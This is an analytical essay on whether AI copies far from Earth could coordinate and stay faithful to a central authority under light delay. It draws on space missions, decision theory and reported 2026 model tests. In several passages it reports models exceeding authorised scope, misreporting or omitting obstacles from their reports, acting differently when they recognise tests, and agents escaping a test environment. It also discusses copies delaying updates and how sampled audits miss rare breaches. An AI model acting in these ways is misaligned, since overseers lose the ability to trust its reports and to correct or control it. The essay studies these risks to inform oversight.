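The number also rises if the agent gets faster while the distance stays the same. Optical fibre carries signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, according to Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of faster computing. At that speed, a signal takes about 0.2 seconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth and return. To a mind 12,000 times faster than ours, that would feel like a 40-minute wait.

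*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* describes human minds copied into computers and running a million times faster. Light takes 2/15 of a second to circle the Earth, which would feel like 37 hours to such a mind. If this is right, very fast minds could be cut off from each other even on Earth.

But the factor of a million comes from comparing a brain running at roughly 200 cycles per second with a computer processor running at 200 million. Clock rate is a poor guide to how fast an AI can think. Today's AI chips run at more than a billion cycles per second, yet an agent may need several seconds for one step. An agent on Earth that takes ten seconds per step can consult any other computer on the planet almost without waiting.

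A long delay also doesn't force a machine to decide alone just because it thinks fast. Perseverance's processor could run about 319 billion cycles during a 40-minute round trip, but the rover can sleep for hours until its next plan arrives. Earth can handle an event if its instructions arrive while acting on them would still help, and the machine's thinking speed doesn't change that time limit. If a dust storm will reach a base in two days, an AI copy there has two days to get advice.

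Thinking speed matters more when other fast machines are involved. Sandberg's example is automated share trading, where trading times had fallen below 10 milliseconds by 2010. He cites estimates that a one-millisecond lead could be worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. A program that must respond within 10 milliseconds can't consult a computer more than 1,500 km away, so a program in London can't consult one in New York before acting. Competition between AI copies on Mars could create the same pressure to respond quickly.

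### How big can one fast system be?

Sandberg argues that very fast computation has to be compact. Suppose two parts of a computer must exchange a question and an answer in every processing cycle. If the cycle lasts a time t and the parts are a distance D apart, the signal has to cover 2D in that time, so

D ≤ ct/2

The paper gives this limit as D < t/c, which can't be right, because a time divided by a speed isn't a distance. A post about planet-sized computers on Sandberg's blog, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, has the correct form. It limits the radius of a spherical computer to ct/4 when a request needs an answer, so the diameter can be at most ct/2.

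| Time for one cycle or decision | Greatest distance between parts | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | The width of a large circuit board |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | |
| 10 seconds | 1.5 million km | Four times the distance to the Moon |
| 40 minutes | 360 million km | Mars in December 2025 |
| 1 day | 13 billion km | Well beyond Pluto |

The limit doesn't depend on the machine's goals or who built it, as Sandberg pointed out in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999). If a computer is larger than the limit, some of its parts can't interact within one processing cycle, however good its design.

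Such a system can still work as a unit. According to the blog post, signals in the human brain can take up to 100 milliseconds to travel between parts, while a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second. A neuron could therefore fire ten times while a signal is in transit, yet the brain still produces one person's decisions. The limit determines which parts can work in lockstep, but an organisation can spread much farther if its members don't need to agree on every step. A group of AI copies that made joint decisions once a day could stretch past Pluto and still hear from every member before each decision.

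### When waiting costs more than a mistake

A distant copy with a decision to make can ask the centre or decide by itself. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) compares the two options by taking the expected quality of each decision-maker's choice and subtracting the expected loss from waiting for it. A machine that has asked for help should take the decision back if the expected loss from further waiting comes to exceed the advantage of the other party's judgement.

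For a delay of known length, the rule is simple. Let p be the copy's chance of making an error, q the centre's, E the cost of an error, w the cost of each minute's wait, and r the number of minutes before the answer arrives. The copy should decide alone when

wr > (p − q)E

Suppose the centre errs 2 per cent of the time and the copy 5 per cent, and each error causes a loss of 100 units. Deciding alone then adds an expected loss of 0.03 × 100, or 3 units. If each minute of waiting adds a loss of 0.1 units, the break-even wait is 30 minutes. The copy should ask the centre when Mars is at its nearest and a signal's round trip takes 6.2 minutes. When the round trip takes 40 minutes, it should decide alone, even if the centre could answer instantly.

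All these figures are invented, and changing them one at a time shows how much the answer depends on the decision:

| Change to the example | Break-even wait | Best choice with a 40-minute round trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | Decide alone |
| An error costs 1,000 units | 5 hours | Ask |
| The copy can undo an error for 10 units | 3 minutes | Decide alone |
| The copy errs only 3 per cent of the time | 10 minutes | Decide alone |
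| Waiting costs 0.01 units a minute | 5 hours | Ask |

So one copy could reasonably settle some questions alone and refer others to Earth on the same day. If a question has a break-even wait of five hours, the copy should ask Earth even from Saturn. It should act first and report later when its mistakes would be easy to undo.

AI copies may gain less from asking for help than today's spacecraft do. A rover's controllers have far more knowledge of engineering and geology than is built into its software, so asking them usually improves the decision. But an AI copy may run the same model as the centre and reason just as well. If it also has the same information, p equals q, and the copy should not wait if delay does any harm. Waiting is worthwhile only when the centre has information the copy lacks, such as what copies elsewhere have found or what people on Earth now want. On a purely local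 problem, the copy may judge better than the centre, in which case it should decide alone however short the delay.

### What went wrong with a five-minute limit

Scerri and colleagues at the University of Southern California saw a cruder rule work badly in their own office, where software assistants arranged meetings, ordered meals and found speakers. An early version learned from its users' habits when to ask before acting. If a user didn't reply, the assistant waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room.

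The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer before the assistant acted. This helped at first, but when the system ran 24 hours a day, one assistant mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after its user did not reply in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The five-minute limit did not account for how bad a wrong decision would be. The researchers replaced it with software that planned a series of moves, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to give them more time to answer, and deciding alone only if they still hadn't. The new version made thousands of these choices over several months, and the researchers judged them consistently sensible.

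A distant copy could also rearrange its work so that waiting does less harm. In the Mars example, the copy would lose 4 units by waiting 40 minutes, which is more than the 3 units it would expect to lose by deciding alone. Suppose it loses 0.5 units by rearranging its work, but then loses only 0.05 units for each minute it waits. Its total loss from asking is then 2.5 units, so asking becomes the better choice.

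A copy waiting for a distant centre knows the earliest time a reply could arrive. In that respect, its wait is easier than waiting for a colleague, who may answer in a minute or never. If waiting was worthwhile at the start and nothing has changed, it is still worthwhile halfway through, because less of the wait remains. Once the reply is overdue, the copy has a reason to reconsider.

The rule depends on the copy judging its own reliability correctly. A copy that errs 5 per cent of the time but estimates the figure at 2 per cent will decide without asking. The California system partly addressed this by letting users forbid certain actions or require the assistant to hand over certain decisions. Mission teams do much the same when they limit a spacecraft's authority in advance instead of relying on the craft to recognise what it does badly.

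### The case that delay splits the collective

Sandberg compares controlling fast, distant systems to governing an empire. A capital can't hold a rebellious province if the rebels can dig in before its troops arrive. Empires could respond by giving local governors the power to act quickly. Sandberg expects that if computers get faster and signals don't, there will be stronger reasons to decentralise in the same way. He also expects some parts of a system to gain an incentive to break away because a slow centre holds them back.

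An exchange moves only as fast as its slowest participant, so fast AI systems have a reason to deal mostly with each other. A thousand AI copies running a base on Mars could consult each other in a fraction of a second and settle hundreds of questions before an answer to the first arrived from Earth. Each decision would affect the next, so instructions from Earth would often be based on conditions that had already changed.

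The copies would need their own way to settle disputes and divide power, materials and computing time. After some years, the base would have institutions and a history that Earth knew only from reports. It would then make sense to call the base a separate actor, even if its values hadn't drifted.

This argument is plausible, but an analogy with empires can't show how likely the outcome is. Distance didn't break up every empire, and Sandberg gives local governors as an example of how to keep an empire working. The outcome depends largely on whether the copies' urgent decisions are also the important ones. A base that has to repair its air pumps before Earth can answer acts alone without setting policy for the whole collective.

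### The case that it holds together

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* also describes how a very large system could stay unified. Nearby parts would be closely synchronized, and groups of parts would communicate with each other more slowly. The whole system could then act at a slow pace suited to its size, even if its individual members thought so fast that the outside world seemed frozen to them.

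Sandberg points out that human societies already have layers like this. Fashions and social norms change faster than laws, and laws change faster than constitutions. He warns that control fails when the layers become disconnected, and suggests that this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators didn't understand the new financial products.

Space missions work in layers too. Perseverance makes thousands of choices that no one on Earth approves individually, but it makes them within the ground team's plans, which serve scientific aims that last for years. With a 40-minute round trip, Earth and Mars could exchange about 13,000 questions and answers in a year, one after another, which is plenty for aims that change once or twice a year.

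AI copies could also coordinate without waiting for replies if, like the Starling satellites, each worked out the group's plan from shared information. Two copies 20 light-minutes apart could do this by basing joint plans only on facts at least 20 minutes old, which both should have by then. The plans would leave out more recent events, and a lost message could still lead the copies to different plans. The copies would also have to avoid the random choices that many AI models make when they generate text, because those could lead to different plans even from the same facts.

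Perseverance keeps to its role in the mission partly because its software can't invent a scientific goal. A capable AI copy, however, could form its own strategy and carry it out before the centre replied. Shared plans would then hold the collective together only if the copies kept treating them as binding.

Judging by delay alone, the case that the copies would stay united seems stronger within the solar system. Delay makes a copy decide alone whenever waiting would do more harm than the centre's advice would do good, but that doesn't give the copy different aims. Local decisions would split the collective only if they also changed its strategy faster than the centre could revise it. That is hard to imagine on Mars if the strategy changes over months, but much easier at the nearest star beyond the Sun, where a signal's round trip takes more than eight years.

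### Where the computers are in 2026

Almost all AI computing still happens on Earth, though a few systems have reached orbit. *Eyes turn to space to feed power-hungry data centers* (Urbain, 2025) reports that the American company Starcloud launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying an Nvidia AI chip in November 2025. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit.

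Much larger projects are still plans. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). That August, Elon Musk had said the company would launch its first orbital AI computing system in the last quarter of 2027 and reach significant scale in 2028, according to insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν* (2026).

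Cost is a serious obstacle. Rick Ward, who founded a company that makes small computers for satellites, said in November that computing in orbit costs far more than on the ground. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) also gives an estimate that cooling one megawatt of computing in space takes about 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres) of panels. A large data-centre site on Earth can use 1,000 megawatts.

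SpaceX's satellites would orbit at 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. At the speed of light, the round trip to a satellite directly overhead would take 3.3 to 6.7 milliseconds. Even if other satellites relayed the signal halfway around the planet, the round trip would take only about 0.15 seconds. For an agent that took ten seconds per step, that delay would be less than 2 per cent of a step.

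Delays this short can still affect which computing jobs suit orbit. A start-up called Orbital, which plans to launch its first test satellite in April 2027, intends to run finished AI models in space but not to train new ones. The company's reason is that training needs thousands of closely linked chips with almost no delay between them, according to Cash.Online's *Orbital plant erste Testmission für KI-Rechenzentren im All*. Requests to a finished model are independent, so separate satellites can handle them.

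This fits the size limit, since chips that had to exchange a question and an answer every microsecond could be no more than 150 metres apart. But if a training method let the chips communicate less often, they could be farther apart.

Ward's reason for putting computers on satellites is that the satellites, like Earth Observing-1, would collect more pictures than they could send down. This has little to do with waiting for instructions. An AI copy would have to be 1.5 million km from the centre, about 1,500 times as far away as the highest of SpaceX's planned orbits, for a signal's round trip to last even one ten-second step.

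## Would distant AI copies stay faithful to the centre's instructions?

An AI copy that acts alone can still do what the centre wants. Spacecraft do, because mission teams limit the craft's authority, give it a safe state for emergencies, update it at each contact and control changes to its software. All four practices could help with AI copies, but none transfers completely. Limited authority is the hardest to transfer, because a general AI can reinterpret its instructions in ways that flight software can't.

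### How identical copies come to differ

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Two copies with the same weights still behave differently if their inputs differ. A copy on Mars that has recorded three pump failures will probably rely on pumps less than a copy on Earth that has only the manual. If each copy keeps notes from one job to the next, the notes become part of its later inputs, so the difference lasts.

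Further training changes a copy more deeply because it alters the model's weights. A copy that trained on its own experience might get better at repairing a Martian base, but the same training could shift how it balances speed against caution, and nobody on Earth would have tested the result.

Copies also differ while updates from the centre are in transit. Suppose the centre releases a new version every month. Light delay would leave a copy on Mars out of date for about 20 minutes each time, but a copy at the nearest star, just over four light-years away, would always be about 50 versions behind. For the Mars copy, file size could be a bigger problem than distance. If the weights fill one terabyte and the link runs continuously at 2 megabits per second, each version takes 46 days to send, so the copy would fall further behind every month. The centre would have to send only the parts that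 had changed, or release new versions less often.

Two copies running different versions may make different plans from the same facts, and then the method that lets the Starling satellites work without a leader would not work. The centre could tell every copy to switch versions at a set time, late enough for the new version to reach the farthest one, but a copy that received a damaged file would still miss the switch.

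### A correct order that arrives too late

Suppose a copy runs the cooling system of a base on Mars, 20 light-minutes from Earth. The base has two pumps and needs only one.

| Time | At the base | At the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Pump A starts to leak, and the copy reports it. Pump B is in reserve | |
| 10:20 | | The report arrives |
| 10:30 | | The centre orders the copy to shut down A and use B |
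| 10:35 | The copy tests B, which seizes | |
| 10:50 | The order arrives | |
| 10:55 | | The news about B arrives |

The order was correct when the centre sent it, but a copy that obeyed it at 10:50 would switch off the only working pump. If the centre took another ten minutes to respond to the news about B, its correction would arrive at 11:25, after 35 minutes without cooling.

CADRE's rovers check whether a late task is still feasible, but that check wouldn't help here, because the copy could still shut down the pump. The centre could instead tell the copy to shut down A only if B is running, and otherwise to change nothing and report back.

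How often would this matter? If the relevant facts change at random, λ times a day on average, the chance that at least one has changed before the order arrives is

1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the age, in days, of the information behind the order. In the pump example, the information is 50 minutes old. If the facts change once a day on average, about 3 per cent of orders would arrive out of date. At Saturn, with a three-hour round trip and the same ten minutes of thought, the figure would be 12 per cent. At the nearest star it would be practically all of them, so a centre that far away could usefully send only aims and rules that hold for years.

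Conditions also work only if someone at the centre thinks of them. A capable copy might work out that the order was meant to keep the base cool and leave A running, which no command sequence could do. But a copy that can set aside an order because the order's purpose no longer applies can set aside other orders too. The centre would learn of the refusal at 11:10, and the copy's explanation could seem just as reasonable if its judgement were wrong.

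### Limits that a general AI can reinterpret

Perseverance's Onboard Planner can't invent activities, so its designers don't have to trust it to stay within its plan file. A general AI can write programs, use tools and find new ways to reach a goal. If a limit exists only as an instruction, whether it holds depends on how the AI interprets it.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) draws the same contrast in describing four kinds of probe. An Explorer carries out a mission that people have defined in detail, in a star system they have already studied from afar. Its designers fix its possible actions in advance, and Hein and Baxter expect it to perform badly in surroundings unlike those it trained for. A Philosopher sets its own scientific goals and can build new equipment. A Founder prepares a home for colonists, and an Ambassador handles contact with aliens.

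Hein and Baxter consider building the Philosopher probe as a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will earn it a higher score. It can also rewrite the scoring rule. They leave open how anyone could make sure that such a machine does no harm, so the probe best able to cope with an unknown star system would also be the hardest for its makers to limit.

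AI companies already face a milder form of this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and it sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had also become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so greater ability hadn't made it more obedient.

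The UK's AI Security Institute saw something closer to reinterpretation in simulated security tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope, then went ahead because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It completed an unauthorised simulated attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests left out OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it recognised a simulation, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The reasoning is more worrying than the rate, because it led the model to set aside a limit it had recognised. Flight software can't reason its way around a limit like this, although it can be given the wrong one.

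OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By then it had resumed training its most capable models, but only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Like the plan file, this limit holds however the model interprets its task. A copy that runs a distant base would be harder to confine, because it needs the pumps, power supply and radio to do its job. The centre could still put the most dangerous equipment behind locks that open only on a command from Earth, if the base can safely wait for one.

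### How long could a copy work unattended?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a human would need. A model succeeds half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent time horizon, and four times in five at its shorter 80 per cent horizon. On METR's original chart, these horizons doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

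Success rates of 80 and 50 per cent are low for a space mission. If a copy had to complete ten separate jobs between contacts, each at its 80 per cent horizon, it would get all ten right about 11 per cent of the time. At its 50 per cent horizon, it would do so about once in 1,000 attempts. Perseverance's planners want overrunning activities to disrupt fewer than one plan in 100. A copy could come much closer to that standard on shorter jobs, but it would need more of them to fill the same period.

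The trend in AI time horizons is also easy to misread. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon at 80 per cent success on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

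In one of the tasks in METR's update that depend on judgement, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A distant copy would face many questions that need judgement, because the centre could settle only the predictable ones before the copy left. Even a very long time horizon wouldn't make a copy faithful, because it measures whether the model can finish a task, not whether it stays within its authority.

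### When the copy is unsure

A spacecraft enters safe mode when a measurement crosses a limit, but an AI copy that has misread its instructions may have no such signal and could carry on with complete confidence. Safe mode also requires a harmless state to fall back on. An inhabited base can't switch off its air supply, so its default would have to be to keep vital systems running and start nothing new.

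Developers want agents that push through obstacles, so they have a reason to train models not to stop. OpenAI calls the habit of giving up before a task is complete "model laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra gave up early less often, but it could also carry on without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was difficult to find.

Hein and Baxter note that today's probes essentially wait for new orders whenever they meet something unfamiliar, but a probe at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, couldn't. For contact with aliens, they suggest that people debate and agree on a protocol before launch, weighing what contact might offer against the risk of revealing Earth's existence. The protocol would be much like a command sequence for a planetary flyby, except that nobody knows what the probe will meet.

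### What a contact can put right

A ground team resynchronises with a spacecraft using mostly data from sensors and simple programs. An AI copy, however, chooses what to put in its report.

That choice can mislead the centre. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two November models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In the pump example, a report that omitted B's failure would lead the centre to make plans that relied on a pump that didn't exist.

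The centre therefore needs records that the copy can't edit, such as pump readings from separate hardware. It may not have the bandwidth to download them all, but it can check a sample. If the copy has overstepped its authority m times, and the centre inspects a random fraction f of the records, the chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If the centre checks 5 per cent of a copy's actions, it has a 95 per cent chance of catching a copy that has overstepped 60 times, but only a 40 per cent chance if the copy has done so ten times. It would miss a single serious breach 19 times in 20. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated breaches, but it won't reliably catch a rare one that does irreversible harm.

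When the centre resynchronises a copy, it must also decide what to do with the copy's notes. Deleting them brings the copy back to the centre's instructions but loses what it learned about the base, while keeping them may also preserve whatever caused the copy to deviate.

### Who changes the software?

The practice of letting only the centre change the software seems easy to carry over from space robots to AI copies. The centre can freeze each copy's weights and set its computer to accept only files with the centre's digital signature, a code that others can't forge. Hein and Baxter suggest sending a newer AI to a probe by radio if the technology is advancing quickly at home, and point out that mission teams already update flight software remotely.

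A distant copy could confirm from an update's signature who sent it and still not install it. It might delay an update that would change its aims, so installation shouldn't depend on its consent. The copy would also need an off switch outside its own control, as Remote Agent had, but this is hard to arrange if the copy maintains all the hardware.

The centre also has to test each new version. Perseverance's Onboard Planner gained authority in stages, and AI copies could do the same, first near Earth and then farther out. Hein and Baxter consider the outer solar system the more realistic place to test an interstellar AI, because the delay prevents people from intervening. But a good record in a trial is weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested, a problem that no rover software has. OpenAI reports more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

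This practice also depends on people at the centre understanding the changes they send. After an 11-week investigation of how Anthropic uses AI in its research, METR reported in November 2026 that human researchers remained in control. But it attributed most of the recent speed-up in the company's progress to AI and saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If AI systems eventually write the updates, the rule that only the centre may change the software will offer less protection than it does for a rover.

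### Stasis or limited extent

Corrections from the centre are of little use if they take years to arrive. *Far coordination*, an EA Forum post that its author calls early and rough, considers how a civilisation could stay united across distances too great for communication. Its argument relies on a computation having the same result everywhere, just as two plus two makes four on Earth and in the Andromeda galaxy. A colony that carries its parent civilisation's way of making decisions could therefore work out what the parent would decide.

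The post describes two ways to do this. The colony could give its leading positions to exact copies of the parent's leaders, or it could choose its own leaders and consult simulations of the parent's. The parent would keep simulations of the colony's leaders in return. An AI centre can copy itself by sending its weights as a file, which human leaders cannot do.

However, the file can show only what the centre would have decided at the time the file was sent. After that, the two sides have different experiences, and their values or ways of deciding may drift apart. Small errors in the simulations may also add up. A leader may die or lose office, leaving the colony to consult a simulation of someone who no longer makes the centre's decisions.

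Backups can replace a lost decision-maker, and repetition can remove most random errors. If a single run of a simulation matches the original nine times in ten, the majority answer of five independent runs matches it more than 99 times in 100. Repetition can't correct drift, though, because an outdated simulation will keep giving outdated answers.

To prevent drift, the decision-makers could freeze their values or write them into a fixed constitution. This works at any distance but ends moral and political change, including change for the better. If only the leaders froze their values, citizens could be governed by values they had long abandoned. The decision-makers could instead resynchronise with each colony, perhaps every hundred years for one at Alpha Centauri. Each side would then replace its simulations and question any surprising differences. This allows values to change, but it works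 only for colonies close enough to stay in touch.

The post presents this as a choice between stasis and limited extent, but a simple model suggests a sliding scale. Suppose the values of parent and colony each shift by v a year, and the two stay united as long as the gap between them is less than G. At each resynchronisation, the colony adopts the values in the parent's latest message, which left d/c years earlier. It then drifts for R years until the next one. If the two sides drift in opposite directions, they stay united only if

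v(d/c + 2R) < G

If one side alone would take 100 years to drift as far as G, resynchronising every 20 years keeps a colony united with its parent up to 60 light-years away. Even constant contact extends this limit only to 100 light-years. Halving the rate of drift would then raise it to 200 light-years, and only stopping drift completely would remove it. Real values can't be reduced to one number, but the post's compromise also lies between the extremes, fixing a constitution after long reflection and letting societies change within it.

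Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes fixing much less in advance. Every probe would carry a powerful AI that enforced a short universal code, including bans on seizing others' property or creating suffering on a vast scale, and otherwise let the colonists govern themselves. Enforcement has to be local because news of a violation could take millions of years to reach another galaxy. Legitimate authorities could still change the code, but each change would travel no faster than light, so the probes' AIs would enforce different versions in different places.

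A weakness of both proposals is that identical copies share their flaws. If each nightwatchman design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw and all the nightwatchmen use the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they are all flawed. With 20 independent designs, it is almost impossible that all are flawed, but there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one is. Forethought worries that a single rogue colony could endanger all the others. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code, which no one could give for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

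A milder form of freezing may already be happening. *carving up the future*, another EA Forum post, suggests that companies could be locking in large assumptions when they write documents on how their models should behave, especially if AI systems resist change or help shape their successors.

### Why copies might do better than colonists

AI copies have some advantages over human colonists. A human governor has different experiences and ambitions from the ruler who sends them, so the ruler can only guess what they will do. AI copies start with the same training, and the centre can run the same model on the same facts. In the pump example, it could give a copy on Earth the order and the news that B had seized, and see whether that copy leaves A running. This would help the centre word its orders so that a distant copy would interpret them correctly.

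A copy that understands the purpose of its orders could also be more faithful than a command sequence. Mars Global Surveyor's emergency orientation was meant to keep the craft alive. A system that understood this might have noticed the battery overheating and turned away from the Sun, which would have served the ground team better than following the stored instructions.

This is a strong reply to the problem of outdated orders, and it gives some reason to expect the copies to drift less than human colonists would. But it does little about a flaw that all the copies share. If GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority because of its training, other copies would have the same tendency, and a copy checking another's work might accept the same justification for doing so. Copies can also agree with each other without obeying the centre. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents were involved in a 2026 incident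 in which agents left their test environment while trying to complete their assigned task.

Because the copies share their training, the centre can at least look for such flaws at home, much as Perseverance's team rehearses with a nearly identical rover on Earth. It can give a local copy the distant copy's notes and observations and see how the local copy responds. This test will be reliable only if those notes and observations are complete, and the centre has to get most of them from the distant copy itself.
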